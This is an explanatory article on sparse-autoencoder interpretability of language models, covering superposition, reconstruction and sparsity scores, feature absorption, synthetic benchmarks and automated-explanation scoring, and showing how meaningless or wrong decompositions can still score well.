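# Interpretability metrics that meaningless decompositions of neural networks can still satisfy

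## What a decomposition is and when it counts as meaningless

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behavior. A large network produces too many internal numbers to read one by one, so researchers usually begin by rewriting them as combinations of simpler parts. This rewriting is called a decomposition. Each part should stand for something the network represents, such as a topic, a grammatical role, or a security flaw in code.

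Nobody has a list of what a language model really represents, so researchers can't check the parts of a decomposition against one. They rely on indirect scores that measure how closely the parts add up to the original numbers, how few parts that takes, and how well a short verbal description of a part predicts when the part is active. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on these scores. Networks that had learned nothing, and sets of parts that stayed close to random, often scored nearly as well as trained ones.

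### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer, the network computes a list of $n$ numbers for each token, based on that token and the ones before it. These numbers are the layer's activations. Together they form a vector, a point in an $n$-dimensional space. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that many of these experiments use, $n$ is 2,304.

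The most obvious decomposition treats each neuron as a part. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is one entry in the list. This would work well if each neuron responded to one thing, such as the color blue or legal language, but many neurons respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human reader. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and any short description of one is likely to be false.

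The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It assumes that each feature, meaning each variable the network represents, has its own direction in the space of activations. An activation vector is then a weighted sum of directions:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present (zero if absent), and $m$ is the number of features. The hypothesis is that $m$ is much larger than $n$ and that nearly all the $a_j$ are zero on any one token.

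A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a measurement along one of them picks up a little of its neighbors. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions form a regular pentagon with 72° between neighbors. If two neighboring features are both present at strength 1, a measurement along either direction gives 1.31, of which 0.31 is interference from the other feature.

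Interference does little harm as long as features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120° apart. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, measurements along the three directions give 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the exact strengths. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from one where no feature is present. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, but only if they seldom occur together.

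Superposition is less well established in large language models than the popularity of the idea suggests. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in tiny networks and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, because they can occur without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie exactly along two neurons. Turning both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and so do not overlap.

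### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is right, the natural parts are the directions $f_j$, and the task is to find them from activations alone. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Those units are its latents. An encoder decides which latents fire:

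$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}})$$

A decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from them:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j d_j$$

The number of latents, $M$, is commonly 16 to 64 times $n$. Each row of the matrix $W^{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern, and multiplying the matrix by $x$ measures how closely the activation matches each pattern. The vector $b^{\text{enc}}$ shifts the level at which each latent starts to fire. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of $z$ can be exactly zero. Latent $j$ has strength $z_j$ and adds its decoder direction $d_j$ to the reconstruction in proportion to that strength. The vector $b^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. The directions $d_j$ make up the dictionary.

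Training adjusts these quantities to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j \right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over activations from a large body of text. The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second penalizes total latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers would rather penalize the number of active latents (L0), but that count stays constant under small adjustments, so it provides no gradient for training.

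Training can lower this loss without making any latent inactive. Halving every $z_j$ and doubling the length of every $d_j$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder directions or, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) does, by multiplying each $z_j$ in the penalty by the length of $d_j$. Many newer designs drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents instead.

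Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model at the time. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 fired on a given token, and together they reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Results like this made the method popular, and many of the latents do look like plausible features.

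The true directions $f_j$ do not appear in the loss, which compares $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and penalizes activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) aimed for a dictionary with a closely matching direction for every feature of the network, but the loss promotes this only indirectly. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no gold standard for the quality of a dictionary and were using the loss as a proxy.

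### Three ways to fail

A decomposition with good scores can still fail to describe what a network has learned, in ways that call for different tests.

A decomposition may be meaningless because the network is untrained, with random weights and no learned computation for a dictionary to capture. An SAE trained on such a network will still find something, because text has structure of its own and random layers preserve much of it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the usual scores often look much the same for trained and random networks. They also concede that the SAE may be describing the random network quite faithfully, since preserving the structure of its input is a basic sort of computation. The latents in this case need not be noise, but it is meaningless to claim that they reveal anything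 the model learned.

The network can also be trained while the dictionary is largely random. The activations may contain thousands of real features, but the decoder directions, or the patterns that decide when latents fire, stay at or near their random initial values. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately built such dictionaries by freezing parts of the SAE, and they came close to normal ones on several standard scores. A latent in such a dictionary may fire on recognizable text even though its direction depends little or not at all on the network under study.

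Even when both the network and the dictionary are trained, the dictionary may divide the features in the wrong places. Barez and colleagues describe a latent that seems to detect words starting with S but does not activate on "short", because a separate latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Anyone using the general latent as a detector would unknowingly miss that word. Larger dictionaries also tend to split one latent of a smaller dictionary into several, which may or may not bring them closer to the units the network uses. When researchers train the same SAE twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents recur, and at most one of two conflicting dictionaries can be the correct list of features.

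A dictionary whose latents don't match the network's own units is wrong but not meaningless. Its latents still carry information about what the network learned, and some may work well for detecting a topic or steering the model's output. The difference between a random dictionary and a wrong one is partly a matter of degree, since training starts from random directions and may move some of them a long way and others hardly at all.

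### Null models and the saliency-map checks

Researchers can test whether a score can detect a meaningless decomposition by building one and scoring it. A null model is a case built to contain none of the structure that a method is supposed to find.

The best-known example comes from neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was common at the time. According to the analysis, parts of the salmon's brain responded to the emotions in the pictures. This false result arose because the analysis made a great many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple classifier using its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews could tell favorable sentences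 from unfavorable ones better than chance, though the network had never learned anything about sentiment.

The precedent in machine learning is a set of tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered when a network classified an image. There were many methods for drawing these maps, and researchers often judged them by how convincing the maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, block by block from the output downward, and redrew the maps at each step. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced.

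Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network was random. For two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, although the signs of the pixel values stopped matching the original almost immediately. These methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible in the map regardless of what the network contributes. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

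A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks could only memorize their training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had a sensible basis for its decision.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded only that a map which ignores the weights cannot help anyone debug a trained model, because it would look the same if the model were broken. Such a map might still reflect the network's architecture, which could be enough for some purposes.

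The same logic applies to SAEs. A score well above random guessing may be no higher than the score of a random network, and only the comparison with a random network bears on learning. This comparison need not take much computation. If the trained network scores higher than each of 20 randomized copies, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5%. This test does not measure the size of the difference, and a tiny advantage over a random network, even a reliable one, is weak evidence that the SAE has found the trained network's learned features.

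Each null model also tests for only one way a decomposition can be meaningless. Randomizing the network tests whether a score depends on what the network learned. Freezing part of the SAE while the rest trains as usual tests whether the score depends on what that part learned. Neither control detects a trained dictionary that divides the features wrongly, because such a dictionary may well beat both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the correction of these artifacts "a low bar" for a similar reason, since several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. To detect this error, researchers need something to compare the dictionary with, such as artificial data whose features they chose themselves.

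### What a passing score is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often meaningless decompositions pass too. Take some invented figures. Suppose 80% of meaningful decompositions pass a test and 70% of meaningless ones do, and suppose that before the test the odds are even. Then

$$P(\text{meaningful} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.53$$

Passing the test raises the probability that the decomposition is meaningful from 50% to about 53%. If only 5% of meaningless decompositions passed, it would raise the probability to 94%. In both calculations, 80% of meaningful decompositions pass, so a researcher who has tested only decompositions believed to be good cannot tell which case applies.

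A test can be worth running even when passing it is only weak evidence that a decomposition is meaningful. Suppose every meaningful decomposition passes, but so do 70% of meaningless ones. Any decomposition that fails is then meaningless, but if a decomposition had a 50% chance of being meaningful before the test, passing raises that only to 59%. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the standard SAE benchmarks may be roughly this kind of test.

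Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help much. If a decomposition passed four independent tests with the 80% and 70% pass rates, the probability that it is meaningful would rise only to 63%. The tests are probably not independent, and if whatever lets a random dictionary pass one test also lets it pass the next, the later passes add almost no evidence.

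## Reconstruction and sparsity: how a wrong dictionary reaches a good score

Most comparisons between SAEs mainly measure how well an SAE rebuilds the activations and how many latents it needs to do so. Neither quantity depends on the network's true features, so a wrong dictionary can do well on both.

### How the scores are computed

Explained variance compares the SAE's errors with those of a very crude guess, which is to predict the average activation for every token:

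$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. An SAE that does no better than predicting the average activation scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

Explained variance gives weight to a direction according to how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the network makes any use of that direction. Loss recovered measures the effect on the network's output instead. The researcher substitutes $\hat{x}$ for $x$ while the network is running and records its cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched network, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero, then

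$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that, on the loss recovered metric, an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that high percentages are easy to reach. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the untouched network, 11.0 with zeros and 3.4 with the SAE. The loss recovered is 95%, but the rise of 0.4 means the network gives the correct next token about a third less probability (as a geometric average).

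### Ranking methods on a frontier

Using fewer latents normally makes the reconstruction worse, so it is hard to judge a method from a single pair of scores. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of the same design at different values of L0 and plot reconstruction against L0, which gives a curve called the reconstruction-sparsity frontier. One design beats another if it reconstructs better at the same L0 or equally well with fewer latents.

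In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) drew such curves for seven designs, using more than 200 SAEs. Four of the designs matter here. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest latents on every token. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, so the number per token can vary but averages $k$. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, below which it stays off. Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. This encourages the latents in the smallest groups to represent general concepts.

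Below an L0 of 100, the designs separated clearly, with BatchTopK first and Matryoshka fifth. But in the usual range of L0, Matryoshka did best on five of the benchmark's eight metrics, including several that test whether separate concepts get separate latents. Karvonen and colleagues call the frontier necessary but not sufficient. They give the extreme case of a dictionary of unlimited width, with one latent for every activation that ever occurs. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but researchers would learn nothing from it about how the network represents anything.

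According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), progress on SAE design consists largely of small changes, such as a different sparsity penalty, and later work builds on whichever variant scored best. If the score is misleading, the mistaken choice carries over into later designs.

### When a sparse decomposition is unique

The reconstruction-sparsity frontier would be a reliable guide if no dictionary except the true one could achieve the best scores on it. A body of mathematical work, most of it older than SAEs, addresses when this condition holds.

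Suppose first that the dictionary is known and the task is only to find which directions are active. If two different codes, each with at most $k$ active directions, produce the same activation, then subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most $2k$ directions that cancels to zero. So the code is unique if no set of $2k$ or fewer directions can cancel. The size of the smallest set that can cancel is the dictionary's spark, and the condition is

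$$\text{spark}(D) > 2k$$

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable in general, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes, so researchers fall back on cruder conditions. One, from a 2003 theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad, uses the largest overlap $\mu$ between any two directions, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It guarantees a unique code when

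$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

With $\mu = 0.15$ the right-hand side is about 3.8, so the guarantee covers at most three active features. SAEs typically use dozens or hundreds of latents per token. The guarantee is conservative, so codes with many more active features may still be unique, but their uniqueness can't be assumed.

An SAE must also find the dictionary, which is harder. The order of the directions is always arbitrary, and so is the length of each, since a longer direction with a smaller strength gives the same result. Both ambiguities are harmless. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and there is enough data, any dictionary that rebuilds the data exactly with at most $k$ directions per sample must match the true one, except in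 the order and lengths of its directions.

"Enough data" here means several samples from every possible combination of $k$ features. With 3,200 features and 20 active at a time, one version of the theorem assumes about $10^{53}$ samples. That many are sufficient but not necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives guarantees with much weaker requirements. They allow for noise and for a dictionary larger than the true one, and they require samples from only a polynomial number of the combinations.

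Even so, SAEs don't meet the assumptions of these theorems. Their reconstructions are far from exact, often missing 15 to 35% of the variance. Features in language also don't appear in every combination, because some never occur without certain others. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn satisfy the conditions, and that the standard encoder is probably too simple to find the codes the theory describes. Making the dictionary wider doesn't solve this. According to Shi and colleagues, the extra width supplies candidate directions but doesn't establish that they are the model's features.

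### Feature absorption

The problem with missing combinations already appears with two features. Suppose a network represents "animal" by a direction $a$ and "dog" by a direction $d$, both of length 1 and at right angles. Every dog is an animal, so the activation is $a + d$ on a dog token and $a$ on any other animal token. Let 20% of animal tokens be dogs.

The true dictionary $\{a, d\}$ reconstructs all of these tokens perfectly, and so does a dictionary that replaces $d$ with $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction halfway between $a$ and $d$.

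| | $\{a,\ d\}$ | $\{a,\ (a+d)/\sqrt{2}\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on other animals | 1 | 1 |
| Latents active on dogs | 2 | 1 |
| L0 over animal tokens | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| Does the "animal" latent fire on dogs? | yes | no |

The second dictionary gives an identical reconstruction with fewer active latents, so it scores better on the frontier. It also has a lower training loss, because the standard loss penalizes total latent activity, which averages 1.2 for the true dictionary and about 1.08 for the second. If the design allows only one latent per token, the true dictionary has to drop either $a$ or $d$ on every dog, for a mean squared error of 0.2, while the second dictionary still makes no error. The simple encoder can also compute the second dictionary's latents. A latent with the pattern $a - d$ responds with 1 to $a$ and with 0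 to $a + d$, which switches "animal" off on dogs.

A researcher who saw the first latent fire on tokens for cats, horses and birds would reasonably label it "animal", but it would miss every dog if used to detect animals.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure "feature absorption" because the specific latent absorbs the direction of the general one. They produced it with four artificial features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second feature, present in 5% of samples, fire only alongside the first, present in 25%. These are the proportions in the dog example, and the SAE learned the same wrong solution for these two features, though it still recovered the two that remained independent. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the training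 loss in such a hierarchy, so longer training won't fix it.

One could object that the second dictionary isn't wrong, since nothing in the activations makes $\{a, d\}$ the right answer, and "dog" and "animal other than a dog" is a good way to sort these tokens. The objection fails only if the network treats $a$ as one variable, for instance because a later layer reads it on both dogs and cats. Settling this requires looking at how the network uses the direction.

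Chanin and colleagues did so in Gemma-2-2B for the "starts with S" latent that misses "short". The latent for "short" pointed only about a fifth as much along the "starts with S" direction as the "starts with S" latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting it had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they first removed its component along the "starts with S" direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect. The network was therefore using that direction on "short" as it did on other words, even though the "starts with S" latent did not fire.

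They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider or sparser ones. Their measure requires concepts whose correct answers are known in advance, in this case first letters, and it counts only clear cases, so it probably understates the problem. When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered generally improved while absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

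### Setting L0 too low

Pure absorption requires that one feature never occur without another. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed with artificial data that ordinary correlations are enough to cause problems if L0 is lower than the number of truly active features.

One experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, all at right angles to each other, so there was no superposition. The features were correlated, and on average 11 were active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features together in every latent, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the true dictionary restricted to the same L0.

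The true dictionary does badly here because it has to leave out more than half of the active features. A latent can make up for some of what is missing, on average, by adding a little of each correlated feature to its own direction and subtracting a little of each anti-correlated one. The paper gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of "not Harry Potter" because French poetry and Harry Potter rarely appear together.

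When L0 is set below its true value, training pushes the SAE away from the correct dictionary, so better training does not help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, meaning that some small changes to it reduce the error. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the exact solution but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the true 2, and the SAE began to mix features during training. A frontier plot could therefore lead someone who had found a language model's true dictionary to discard it.

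An L0 that is too high also produces mixed latents, but many other latents remain correct. SAEs recovered the features when training started with a high L0 and lowered it to the correct value, but remained partly wrong when L0 started low and rose to that value.

The correct L0 for a real model is much less certain. The paper proposes using overlap between decoder directions as a warning sign. Overlap increases when latents mix features, so the average should be lowest near the correct L0. This worked on the artificial data. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, overlap began to rise steeply below an L0 of roughly 200. Predicting labeled concepts from a few latents also worked best around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the paper concludes that most are too sparse.

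That conclusion relies on agreement between two indirect signals. The overlap curve for Gemma is nearly flat over a wide range, so it is more useful for ruling out L0 values that are far too low than for finding the right one. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise because they found that different tasks favor different values. There may also be no single correct L0, since the same value can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

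### A test with 3,200 known features

Absorption depends on correlated features, and the mixing at low L0 depends on both correlated features and a bad setting. Korznikov and colleagues removed both problems and tested whether SAEs would then find the right dictionary.

The true features in this experiment were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of the active features, with random strengths, and each feature was active or inactive independently of the rest. In one setting, every feature had a 0.625% chance of being active. In the other, the chances ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%, to imitate the many rare features that researchers expect in language. About 20 features were active on average in both settings. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

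For each true feature they recorded the cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{\langle f_i, d_j \rangle}{\lVert f_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

With equal frequencies, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. With unequal frequencies, all four SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, about five times as many as the other three, which recovered 7 to 9%.

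An explained variance of 0.67 is easy to reach in this setting. A vector of 100 independent Gaussian numbers contains no features, yet keeping the 20 entries largest in size and setting the others to zero preserves, on average, about 65% of its squared length. A sum of about 20 random directions looks much like such a vector, so a dictionary containing only the coordinate axes, each in its positive and negative direction, would score about 0.65 here. Three of the four trained SAEs barely improved on that.

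Training favors frequent features because a feature's contribution to the error grows in proportion to how often it is active. In the unequal setting, the most frequent 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature occurrences, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss the rarer half of the true features and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. Matryoshka found somewhat more features of intermediate frequency than the other designs but missed some of the most frequent ones.

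TopK's success shows that the true dictionary could be recovered. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to the hard limit of 20 latents on every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than a limit that holds only on average. This explanation is plausible but untested, and a little odd, since the number of active features varied from sample to sample, which BatchTopK allows and TopK does not. The mathematics doesn't rule out recovery either. Any 100 randomly drawn directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark is 101, well above twice the number of active features. But the uniqueness theorems apply only to dictionaries that reconstruct the data exactly or nearly so, and therefore don't cover dictionaries with an explained variance of 0.67.

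### What SynthSAEBench adds

Independent features are unrealistic, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger artificial data set whose features are not independent. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. About 10,900 of the features belong to trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at once, as a dog can be a poodle or a husky but not both. The data set also has random correlations between features, and feature frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%. Each feature overlaps with its closest neighbor by about 0.15 on average, so 34 active features are far too many for the Donoho–Elad guarantee to apply.

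The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because the number of features in a real model is unknown and probably larger than any dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare directions and also use each latent as a detector for its closest feature. They score each detector by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. They tested five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs at each value.

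Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction. They select latents one at a time over $k$ steps, each time taking the latent that best fits the activation and subtracting its contribution before the next step. Yet these SAEs had poor F1 scores and matched the true directions poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than most but had the best latents, much as they do on language models. Their F1 score peaked at about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to isolate.

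The experimenters varied the number of dimensions, and so the amount of overlap between features, to find out what matching pursuit was doing. With more overlap, explained variance rose for matching pursuit even as its match with the true features got worse, while explained variance fell for every other design. Fitting the remainder step by step lets the SAE use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error, even when those directions are wrong. Stronger correlations had a similar but milder effect. Explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, and F1 scores fell slightly.

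This finding conflicts to some extent with the argument in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that encoders need to be more powerful. Both can be right, because a better encoder finds better codes for whatever dictionary it has. This helps if the dictionary is nearly correct, but it also makes a wrong dictionary look better.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery as the cosine similarity between each feature and its closest match, averaged over features.

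| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Recovery, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They correctly read this as confirmation that explained variance can be high when recovery is low. But at an L0 of 20, explained variance puts the four designs in the same order as recovery does, and at 100 the only swap is between two designs that are nearly tied. So in these runs explained variance ranked the designs mostly correctly, even though its level was misleading. Matryoshka comes last, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found its latents to be the best. The two teams trained and scored their SAEs differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified Matryoshka's training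 to keep more of its latents in use, which may explain some of the gap. A ranking that depends on such details of training and scoring is a weak basis for choosing a design.

### What synthetic data cannot show

The experimenters designed every feature in these experiments to be a straight direction, but real features don't have to be. Shi and colleagues describe a counting task in which a language model's representation lies along a curve, which a dictionary of directions splits into separate pieces. It isn't clear what it would mean to recover a variable like that with one latent.

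Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, so the settings are guesses. The data may also lack important phenomena that no one has thought to include. The artificial activations come from a formula and no later layers process them, so they can't be used for an experiment like the one on "short", which tested what the network does with a direction.

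The synthetic results provide a clear counterexample, which is enough to show that good reconstruction from few latents doesn't imply the right features. But the 7 to 9% figure comes from one invented distribution of frequencies, so we can't conclude that SAEs find the same share of the features in Gemma.

The conference version of *SynthSAEBench* presents the benchmark as a lower-bound test, since a design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable, but it assumes that real activations are at least as hard in the ways that matter, and a network might arrange its features in a pattern that random directions lack. Success on the benchmark is an even less reliable guide to real models. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored close to a fully trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's high recovery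 was an artifact of the simplified data. They may be right, but if a random dictionary can score as well as a good one, a near tie does not show that the trained SAE failed to find the features.

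## Automated-explanation scores: what they reward

Reconstruction and sparsity scores apply to an SAE as a whole and don't measure whether a person can understand any of its latents. Automated-explanation scores address this by measuring how well a language model predicts where a latent fires from a short description of it. Language models also write the descriptions, because large SAEs have millions of latents, too many for people to describe and check.

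### The pipeline

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that later benchmarks adapted. They ran a network and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they took 40 short texts in which it was active, marked the activating tokens, and prompted a language model, the explainer, to describe what the texts had in common. They then gave the description and new texts to a second model, the scorer, which predicted which of the new texts activate the latent. The score is high if the predictions match where the latent actually fired.

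Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced this kind of scoring in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older model. In their method, simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly a neuron responds at every token. If $s_t$ is the predicted activation at token $t$ and $a_t$ the real one, the score is the Pearson correlation between them:

$$\text{simulation score} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

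Predicting a number for every token is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that it costs $3,600 to $18,700 per 100,000 latents, depending on the variant, with Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 texts per latent.

Simulation can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description is just "the word stop", the scorer will predict activity at every "stop", but its predictions can still correlate highly with the latent's actual activity.

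In 2024 EleutherAI switched to yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads a whole text and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are highlighted, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. Detection cost about $590 per 100,000 latents in the same comparison, and fuzzing about $680. Yes-or-no questions lose little information, since a latent is off on nearly all tokens and most of the variation in its activity is between off and on.

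The same description can score very differently on detection and fuzzing. One latent in Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" in certain kinds of sentence, and the explainer described it as a linking verb, often in a formal tone. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it identified the right word. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because the scorer also predicted that the latent would fire in many other sentences containing "is".

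### The accuracy version

SAEBench uses a form of detection. For each of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini writes a description from 15 activating texts, then classifies 14 other texts as activating or not. Ten of the 14 are random, two are among the texts that activate the latent most strongly, and two come from a sample weighted by activation strength. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini lists the texts it predicts will activate the latent, or answers "None", and the score is the share of the 14 it classifies correctly.

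A scorer that always answered "None" would be right about the ten random texts and get 71%. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts per latent, so the same strategy would get 50%. A score of 0.8 is therefore much better in the second version than in the first, although both have the same name.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran the SAEBench version five times on one SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. The mean score was 0.839, or about 2.3 mistakes in 14, whereas always answering "None" would give 4 mistakes. The runs agreed so closely that a difference of 0.016 between two SAEs would be reliable. But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. The study could not check this score against known features because artificial activations have no text for a language model to describe.

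### Scoring the "animal" latent by hand

The "animal" latent misses dogs, but an explainer given only the texts that activate the latent may well describe it as "mentions of animals". Assume that 4% of all texts mention an animal other than a dog, 1% mention dogs but no other animal, and the scorer applies the description without mistakes.

In the version with 50 texts of each kind, all 50 activating texts mention animals, so the scorer gets them all right. The other 50 come from the 96% of texts that do not activate the latent, and the scorer is wrong only about those that mention dogs. On average there are $50 \times 1/96 \approx 0.5$ of them, so

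$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{50 + 49.5}{100} = 99.5\%$$

In about 59% of such test sets there would be no dog at all, and the latent would score exactly 100%. The correct description, "animals other than dogs", would also score 100%, so missing every dog costs the latent half a percentage point. The result depends almost entirely on which non-activating texts the researcher chooses:

| Non-activating texts | Expected mistakes in 100 | Expected accuracy |
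|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| 25 random, 25 about dogs | 25.3 | 74.7% |
| 50 about dogs | 50 | 50% |

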